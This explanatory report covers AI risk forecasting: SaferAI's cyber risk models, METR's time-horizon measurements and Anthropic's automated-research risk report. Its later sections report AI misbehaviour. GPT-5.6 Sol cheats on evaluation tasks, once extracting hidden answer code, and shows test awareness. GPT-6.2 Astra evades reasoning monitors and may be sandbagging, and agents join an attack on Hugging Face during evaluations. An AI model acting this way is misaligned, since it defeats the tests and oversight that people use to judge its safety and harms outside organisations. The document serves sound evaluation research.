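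The late-2025 level is itself a rough approximation, because the method assumes that a model which solves one task also solves every easier one, and real models don't. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI used came from an OpenAI system that solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in SaferAI's ordering of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. SaferAI converted this result into a model that solves the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The real system had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones, so an expert imagining the converted model would be picturing a system quite different from the real one.

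The experts had not considered the 14th task, so for the human estimates SaferAI used the next-easier task they had considered. The paper gives that task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is correct, SaferAI should have used the third-easiest task under its rule, and the human estimate for late-2025 AI is probably too high.

### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI gave one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks. Using a model is appealing because nine scenarios need thousands of estimates.

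In the ransomware scenario, which humans also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities of completing each step were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the losses, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the expected loss is calculated by multiplying the estimates together. If three quantities are each estimated at half the human figure, the result is an eighth as large. In the full model, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'.

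Close agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability that starts at 60% or 70% has little room to rise. The number of attackers and the amount of damage have no such limit, and the human experts also disagreed most about those. Their distribution of total losses was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated runs gave a loss below the headline mean.

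Nobody knows whether the human estimates or the language model's were closer to the truth. In other tests, SaferAI found that its simulated experts tended to agree with more cautious human experts and were particularly doubtful that success at competition exercises would help real criminals, as Group B was in the pilot. The disagreement is unresolved, and the language model's agreement with Group B is not independent evidence that Group B is right.

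The five profiles probably aren't five independent opinions, since they share one underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their answers varied less than the humans' did. That model's score also set the Cybench level for late-2025 AI, so in eight scenarios it was in effect estimating how much a model like itself would help a criminal.

Some results seem to be products of the estimation procedure. In the two scenarios where AI appears to reduce the risk, the simulated experts argued that current tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the mean even if the best guess goes up. Suppose the most likely baseline damage is $1 million, with a range of $0.1–10 million. SaferAI's formula for such quantities adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then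 divides by six, which gives a mean of $2.35 million. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8–1.6 million, the mean falls to $1.2 million, about half the baseline mean.

One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. A better check would be to have human experts estimate a second scenario, preferably one of the two in which the risk falls.

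### When steps succeed or fail together

The probability of a whole attack comes from multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and the result can be badly wrong if the steps are related. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, half of all attackers complete each step. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the same skilled half of attackers completes every step, the chance is 50%.

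Reality is likely to be in between. If half the attackers have an 80% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 20% chance, the average for each step is still 50%, but about 16% of attacks succeed.

SaferAI tries to deal with this by asking for the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. In a strict chain, where nobody reaches a step without passing all the earlier ones, multiplying these probabilities gives the correct total without assuming that the steps are independent. For the mixed group of attackers, the correct answers would be 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, because skilled attackers make up a growing share of those who remain. But an expert might answer 50% each time, perhaps because that is the failure rate in an industry survey, and the total would then be 3% when the true figure is 16%. It is hard to tell from the experts' answers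 whether they raised their estimates for later steps to account for this.

The assumption also affects the estimated effect of AI, but in the opposite direction. Suppose AI raises every step from 50% to 60%.

| | Before AI | After AI | Multiplied by | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Steps that succeed or fail together | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 |

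Anyone who treats related steps as independent will therefore underestimate how many attacks succeed and overestimate the factor by which AI increases that number. The factor also depends on how many steps the analyst divides the attack into. The same improvement at each of ten independent steps would multiply the success rate by 6.2. An expert who cautiously raises every estimate a little may not realise how much this raises the overall result.

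The four main factors can also be related. More criminals will presumably attempt an attack if it is more likely to work, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper, but the models do not include this link. For example, there might be either 100 or 300 attackers, each making one attempt, with either a 5% or a 15% chance of success. If both values of each factor are equally likely, the expected number of successful attacks is 20 when the number of attackers and the chance of success are unrelated, and 25 when the larger number always comes with the higher chance.

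### Defences that stay the same

SaferAI's models hold defences constant while attackers improve. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for a small company with no security staff but less plausible for a bank, and over several years it becomes doubtful for almost everyone.

A modest improvement in defense at one step can cancel much of the attackers' gain. In the five-step example, AI raised the overall success rate from 3.1% to 7.8%. If defenders then cut the success rate of one step from 60% to 30%, the overall rate falls to 3.9%, only about a quarter above its original level. Companies that lose more money to attacks also have more reason to pay for such improvements.

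The models also assume that criminals can fully use the AI's abilities, either by getting around a developer's safeguards or by modifying a model whose weights are public. SaferAI left out the chance that safeguards would stop criminals because recent frontier models had remained vulnerable to jailbreaking. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but the treatment of rare disasters and the omission of entirely new kinds of attack lower them, so the results are not a worst case.

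### Many narrow questions or one broad one

One critic of SaferAI's approach would prefer to describe an AI model to the same experts and ask how much damage it will do in a year, much as panels that forecast cybercrime losses do. The experts could then consider anything they think important, including criminals flocking to a profitable attack, companies strengthening their defences, defenders using AI to find their own flaws, and governments stepping in if losses soar. A fixed chain of factors leaves most of this out. This broader question can also include everything known about a particular model, while SaferAI's questions mention only the hardest benchmark task it can solve.

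SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and that groups came closer to agreement on them. It also cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates after splitting a problem into parts. Experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks, and defining the scenario reduces that confusion. A single total also doesn't show which defences would help most.

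The critic does not see easier agreement as an advantage. If experts agree on every narrow question but would disagree about the total, they actually disagree about how the parts fit together, and SaferAI has decided that for them by choosing the structure. The pilot partly supports this objection. Its experts raised questions about the quality of the defences and the time available to the attackers, and a more detailed scenario would have answered both. Their estimates might then have been closer together, but not necessarily more accurate.

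Murray and colleagues also concede in their methodology paper that experts who judge a large step as a whole can draw on knowledge of routes that a detailed model would miss. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate the parts, in which case the combined figure does not describe a coherent attack.

The broad question also has weaknesses. The biology panel that answered one gave a slightly higher risk for AI that succeeded on a written test than for AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Nobody could trace the reason because the respondents hadn't recorded their intermediate steps. With SaferAI's model, a reader who doubts the answer can at least find the number responsible and change it.

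The two methods are also easy to combine. SaferAI had nine experts working on one scenario for weeks, and asking each of them for a total at the start and end would have taken little extra time. If their totals were far below the product of their own estimates, either the model's structure would be missing something, such as defenders' responses, or the experts would not have realised what their answers implied. SaferAI says it would like to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones in future.

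### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI compares its work to WASH-1400, a study of reactor safety that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Regulators had previously relied mainly on physical barriers and wide safety margins. WASH-1400 instead broke possible accidents into sequences of failures and estimated the probability of each. Critics attacked its figures, and in early 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its support for the study. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck and operators made a series of mistakes. WASH-1400 had found that such relatively minor failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Probabilistic analysis later became a standard part of nuclear regulation.

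The precedent is a good reason to publish imperfect estimates, because the study was useful even though its totals were disputed. It gives less reason to believe a cyber model's totals. Engineers can test pumps and valves repeatedly and count the failures, whereas SaferAI has far less data on how often each step of an attack succeeds. Criminals also change their methods when defenders fix a weakness.

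SaferAI has not yet checked its models against records of real incidents, but it has suggested how someone could. One of its ransomware models predicts that the number of attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI models saturate BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly changed, SaferAI would have to revisit its numbers. A rise in losses would be harder to interpret, because AI, defences and trends in crime all change at once, and nobody can observe the same year without AI. SaferAI therefore also proposes publishing predictions before uplift studies, which would test single steps under controlled conditions. Such a study could have helped settle the disagreement in the pilot.

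### If both benchmarks saturate

The risk models can distinguish between AI systems only as long as the benchmarks can. SaferAI's October 2025 simulations used scores of 55% on the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic had run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench. Cybench scores had risen quickly from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20%. The BountyBench leaderboard did not yet include newer models, so the study probably understated what the best systems could do at the time.

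If a model solved every task in both benchmarks, the network would assign it the highest level that the experts considered. A far more capable successor would get the same level, so the estimated loss would not change. On Cybench, a model would reach that level slightly before solving every task, because SaferAI's top level corresponds to the 38th of 42 tasks in order of difficulty.

An analyst could still use the models to compare scenarios, update the baselines or study a change in defences. The analyst could also still separate the leading systems from weaker ones, including openly released systems that criminals can run without restrictions. But a developer deciding whether to release its newest system would learn only that the risk was at least as high as the top benchmark level implied, and only if the experts had judged that level correctly. Replacing the benchmarks would mean asking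 the experts again, which takes about eight weeks and $10,000 for each scenario that humans estimate.

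## Forecasting capabilities that current tests cannot measure

Developers who plan ahead want to know when models will acquire a dangerous ability. Forecasters have been predicting these dates for several years, but most of their forecasts are about test results, so they are only as useful as the tests.

### Forecasters' record on test scores

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model can spread and sustain itself without help) and reasoning about their own situation. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also asked professional forecasters when future models would do well on such tests. The median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the area.

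We are now in that window, but it is hard to say which of the forecasts have come true. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety policy, according to the system card (a developer's report on a new model) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Someone who expected strong cyber capabilities by 2026 could reasonably claim to have been right. But OpenAI used its own threshold rather than DeepMind's tests, and we can only tell clearly whether a forecast about a test came true if somebody keeps running that test on new models.

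On questions that did resolve cleanly, forecasters have often predicted AI progress would take longer than it did. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The biology panel that expected models to match a top virology team after 2030 also predicted too late a date. Karnofsky (2025) had already noted in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI systems were matching people on many new benchmarks much faster than expected, and that durable benchmarks had become difficult to create.

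The errors so far suggest that people underestimate how fast test scores will rise and overestimate how much a given score will matter outside the test. FRI's forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory with AI, and some prominent forecasts of what AI agents can do in real workplaces also look too high. Moving every forecast date earlier would not correct these overestimates.

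### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to build a measure with no maximum score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, METR expects it to complete half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model may need only minutes.

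Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. People first do the tasks, most of which involve software, so that METR knows how long each one takes. METR then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

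where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the values of h and s that best match the recorded successes and failures.

If s is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a four-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

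*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The more common figure is now about four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster can use the latest horizon and the doubling time to calculate when models will reach a horizon of any chosen length.

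*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's fit treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times are all too long or too short by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. That is almost five months of progress in either direction if horizons double every four months. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

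*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a separate reanalysis, questions whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. It used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a trend through the 2-to-30-minute range may mistake a peculiarity of the tasks for a burst of AI progress.

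### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The revised suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Few long tasks have measured times because timing one person on a month-long task requires paying a skilled programmer for a month, and that person may fail.

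METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee adds that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up that winter or the apparent jump was a statistical artefact.

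An invented example shows why the top of the range is so unstable. Suppose that a suite's ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, that s is 1, and that we estimate the horizon from these tasks alone.

| Tasks solved out of ten | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit |

Solving nine tasks instead of eight more than doubles the estimate. METR's actual fit uses all its tasks, which makes the result more stable, but the shorter tasks do little to distinguish two models that both complete nearly all of them. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, under the logistic assumption, a new model needs to solve only one more task to stay on the exponential trend. If that is right, the trend looks smooth partly because of how METR draws it.

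### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test suite had few informative long tasks, and the model cheated on several of them. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

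METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure. It also tried two alternatives, and the three results lead to very different forecasts. The last column shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one working month, if horizons double every four months.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Time to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 15.5 months |
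| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

Going from 11.3 hours to 167 hours is a 14.8-fold increase, which is 3.9 doublings, or 15.5 months. Going from 71 hours to 167 hours takes only 1.2 doublings. Counting from late June 2026, the first forecast is October 2027, the second is November 2026, and the third is some time before the test took place.

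Counting cheats as failures measures what Sol achieved within the rules, but it understates Sol's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly and took a shortcut because one was there. Counting them as successes credits Sol with software engineering it may never have done. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is nearly six working years.

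The ten invented tasks can reproduce the pattern. When a model solves four honestly, cheats on five and fails one, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheats count as failures, 64 if they are discarded and 144 if they count as successes. The results don't show how the model would have done on those five tasks if cheating had been impossible, and more runs in the same flawed environment wouldn't show it either.

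The choice of scoring affects the forecast more than the choice of trend. Shortening the doubling time from four months to 3.6 moves the first forecast from 15.5 months to 14. Even the old seven-month doubling time gives 27 months, a smaller proportional change than the drop from 15.5 to 5 months caused by changing the scoring. Sampling error is also large, since the interval of 5 to 40 hours under the standard scoring corresponds to a wait of 8 to 20 months.

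A forecaster also has to decide how reliable the model must be, because a model with a 50% horizon of one month still fails half of month-long tasks. If the capability of concern is completing such tasks 80% of the time, and s is 1, the 50% horizon has to reach 668 hours, which takes another eight months. The first two forecasts become 23.5 and 13 months, and the third changes from "already passed" to at most about five months away.

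METR did not treat any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based its view of Sol's general level on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible use of the evidence, but METR used the trend to help interpret the test, when a forecaster would normally hope to use the test to check the trend. A model that had jumped ahead of the trend would have been the hardest to recognise this way.

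OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that readers should not regard the evaluation as formal oversight. The standard scoring puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but this ranking also depends on the scoring.

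### METR's November update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

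If a working week is 40 hours, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away, which would take a little over seven months. The new result therefore suggests a date in 2027, between the first two forecasts for Sol. The result is hard to reconcile with a horizon of over 270 hours for Sol, an older OpenAI model, so counting the cheats as successes probably exaggerated Sol's abilities. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks and, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

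The open-ended tasks gave different results. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

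### Tests as lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, make a more general argument that better measurement will not fix this kind of forecast. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they claim that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities, because completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but not upper bounds. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with another prompt, more training or better tools, and testers have no principled way to know when they have got its best performance.

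Their main example is a benchmark on finding and exploiting software flaws. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of one kind of flaw. A second team then gave the same model a different scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and its success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating the original 5% as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

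Forecasts about later models need further assumptions. Many developers look for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous one as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if the precursor appears early enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice. The gap between the two might be shorter than the time between tests. One underlying improvement might produce both abilities at once, or a breakthrough might bypass the expected sequence.

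A dangerous ability can follow its precursor too quickly for a test to detect the precursor first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer tests every six months, horizons double every four months, and the precursor appears at a horizon of 10 hours. If the dangerous ability appears at 40 hours, the developer will run at least one test in the eight months between the two. If it appears at 15 hours, the gap is just over two months, and both could easily appear between one test and the next.

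Their argument is strongest for AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out. For human misuse, testers only have to find what an attacker could find, and they have some advantages. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning, which criminals would not ordinarily have. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

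Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, but risk estimates need only probabilities, and a thorough test that finds nothing should lower the probability that the model has the ability. Successes are not conclusive either. Several of Sol's apparent successes came from cheating, so even a lower bound on ability requires someone to check how the model got its answer.

### Why a test can miss a capability

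Weak elicitation is the most common reason that tests miss a capability. The novices scored low on the virology test when using AI, which suggests that weak elicitation can come from a model's users as well as from its scaffold. Testers are more skilled than novices, but they work to deadlines, while a determined attacker could spend months on a single model.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to correct. A model might do this if it recognises a test for dangerous abilities. METR has published MALT, a data set of natural and prompted examples of behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations, including sandbagging. Researchers can use these examples to check whether their detection methods work, but not to estimate how often a capable model would sandbag unprompted.

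One proposed countermeasure is to train the model further on the dangerous task, so that it reveals whatever ability it has. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples of good performance. It fails for abilities beyond those of any human, because no such examples exist.

Models can also behave differently because they detect a test. METR saw substantial test awareness in Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of this awareness than the previous version and, in some tests, was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor on one set of biology tests, and thezvi mentions sandbagging as a worry. A small drop could equally be noise or a side effect of training, and the score alone isn't enough to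 tell which explanation is right.

Awareness of testing also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR warns that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that tests just before release can't show whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out.

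### What a negative result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a failed test once we know how often the test misses a capability that is there. Take a developer who thinks it 30% likely that a model has a dangerous ability, and assume for simplicity that a model without the ability always fails the test. If the test misses a real capability 20% of the time, the probability after a failure is

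(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.76 = 8%.

If the test misses it 60% of the time, the result is 0.18 / 0.88, or 20%. The model's score is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the test.

| Chance that the test misses the capability | Probability of the capability after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% |
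| 100% | 30% |

A developer who wants the probability that the capability is real to be below 5% needs a test that misses it no more than about 12% of the time. With the harm figures from the first invented example (2% a year if the capability is real and 0.2% if not), the yearly risk is 0.34% with the better of the two tests and 0.57% with the worse one. Subtracting the 0.2% baseline gives the AI model's contribution, which is 0.14 percentage points with the better test and 0.37 with the worse one.

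Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each miss the ability 60% of the time would both miss it 36% of the time, and two negative results would leave a 13% probability that the model has it. If both tests miss the ability because the model detects that it is being tested, the probability stays at 20% after the second negative result, the same as after the first. A long list of reassuring results in a system card may therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

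Developers rarely publish how often their tests miss an ability that a model has, and most probably don't know. They could estimate this rate by training models to hide a known ability, giving them to testers who don't know which ability is hidden, and counting how often the testers miss it. The estimate would be reliable for that sort of concealment, but a model might hide an ability in ways its trainers had not thought of. To estimate how often tests miss abilities because of weak elicitation, developers could retest old models with new methods and count the abilities that the original tests missed.

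Negative results also become less informative over time. Suppose that after negative tests, the developer puts the probability that the model has the ability at 8%, and that each month there is a 5% chance that an update or a better scaffold adds the ability if it is missing. After six months without a new test, the probability is 32%, slightly higher than it was before the first test.

### Capabilities with no test

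Some abilities have no adequate test. Choosing a good research direction is one, because it can take years to learn whether a choice was good, and specialists may disagree even then. Steering a long project with changing goals also lacks an adequate test, as does any capability that nobody has thought of. Forecasters have to rely on proxies, which are abilities they can measure and expect to improve along with the one they care about.

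Coding is the usual proxy for AI research, and the first detailed data on how well this proxy works appeared in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents (AI models that carry out tasks with tools) completed its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

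Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to attack the benchmark forecasts. He finds that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Forecasters had estimated horizons of about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times his figures. They based these estimates on a general index of capability, on which five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam also calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, overstates real performance more than a hundredfold.

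Part of that gap exists because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the code, while OpenAI estimates how long its own work would take a human. Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster than METR's programmers. If specialists were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be a factor of only three or four. He is right that the benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do in a particular workplace on a given day, but his multiples probably overstate how much ability the agents lack.

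Naam's other claim, that real performance is improving far more slowly than the benchmarks, depends on the success rate he chose. Applying the simple curve from earlier to OpenAI's published rates gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and about three hours in October, or one doubling every four to five months, which is close to METR's trend. Naam found slower growth at 80% success, from June to October. Both results could be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because of vague instructions. If so, the proxy's rate of progress is about right, but its level is far too high. A forecaster would then have to add a delay of about 15 months, the time needed to go from three hours to METR's 40 at one doubling every four months.

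METR's research also offers some support for using a proxy to estimate the rate of improvement. METR looked at nine benchmarks in other areas, including mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found rates generally similar to the seven-month doubling in its original work. But all of these benchmarks have results that somebody can check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder where nobody can quickly say what a correct answer is, so judgement may improve more slowly than any of the skills METR looked at. A proxy could instead underestimate the rate if AI speeds up its own development. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before. If that estimate is right, any fixed doubling time would be out of date.

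### Proposed remedies

Harder tasks are the most direct remedy, and METR has already added some. They let testers find the point where a model starts to fail, but they can quickly become too easy. If the horizon doubles every four months, a suite whose longest useful tasks are four times the current horizon lasts eight months, and preparing the tasks takes part of that time. Timing people on such tasks soon becomes impractical, so METR has had to estimate more of the human times, and any error shared by those estimates carries over into the horizons. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks and said much more work was needed.

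Researchers who use records of real work, like OpenAI's, don't have to invent tasks. But these records come from companies with an interest in the result, and outsiders can't easily check how a company estimated how long the work would take a human or judged success. The records also cover what agents do for cooperative employees, so they provide little evidence of dangerous abilities that no employee asks agents to use.

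Precursor tests take few resources to run and could give early warning where the order in which abilities emerge is well understood. Developers can check that order in existing models by looking at whether the milder ability reliably came first and by how much. A pattern across several generations is decent evidence about the next one, but it is weaker evidence after a change in training methods, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

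Forecasters can also report wider intervals. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens METR's intervals by 14%, which is small compared with how much Sol's result changed depending on how cheats were scored. Intervals should therefore cover the analyst's choices as well as sampling error, and METR gave readers more information by publishing all three results than it would have by publishing any one of them with a wider range. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, so that readers can see where human time stops tracking difficulty.

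A developer can account for this uncertainty with a safety margin. Suppose it wants new safeguards in place before any model reaches a one-month (167-hour) horizon, and it tests every six months. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 between tests, and the measurement itself could be too low by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the two gives a margin of 6.5, so the developer should act once the measured horizon reaches 26 hours. Under METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol was below that threshold, at 11.3 hours. Under the other two scorings it was well above it, so the developer would also have to decide before the test how to count the cheating.

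## Judging the risk from automated AI research at Anthropic

AI developers increasingly use their own models to help build the next ones, by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If this makes research much faster, a dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Suppose a developer expects a model to acquire such an ability in 18 months and needs 12 months to build safeguards. If progress doubles in speed, the ability arrives in nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. AI may speed up work on safeguards too, but it helps less with the parts that depend on outside audits or new laws.

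The acceleration could also compound, because a better model helps more with building its successor. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. People would then have less time to test each model and more AI-written work to check.

### "Very low" in February 2026

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of such dangers as Risk Reports. The report for February 2026 concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May. As METR presents it, the case comes down to three premises:

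- A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that can automate research in some important field.
- Opus 4.6 cannot do that. Anthropic's evidence came from test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of staff.
- Anthropic's less capable models cannot do it either.

METR objected that the argument did not account for AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. A model that doubled the speed of human researchers without replacing any of them could still lead to dangerous abilities sooner.

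METR also thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. In earlier research, it had found that it is hard to get calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

A staff survey provides weaker evidence when it is small. If, for example, 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not do their job, up to 18% of the whole staff could still think that it could, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 such answers, the limit would be 3%. A missing answer also matters more in a small survey, especially if it would have come from the one person whose work the model has taken over.

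METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists non-public material that Anthropic shared, including some results of the internal monitoring. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but a developer could have made much the same argument about a model that greatly sped up research without fully automating it.

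METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, assesses risk qualitatively. It considers whether AI systems have the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm, and forecasts that the risk will grow within months. Investigators can examine each of the three factors separately and don't have to invent a percentage. However, a forecast that risk will grow is hard to score later.

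METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. These incidents make it harder to assume that AI agents will stay within their instructions when they do research, but they are not evidence of how fast that research is going.

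### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

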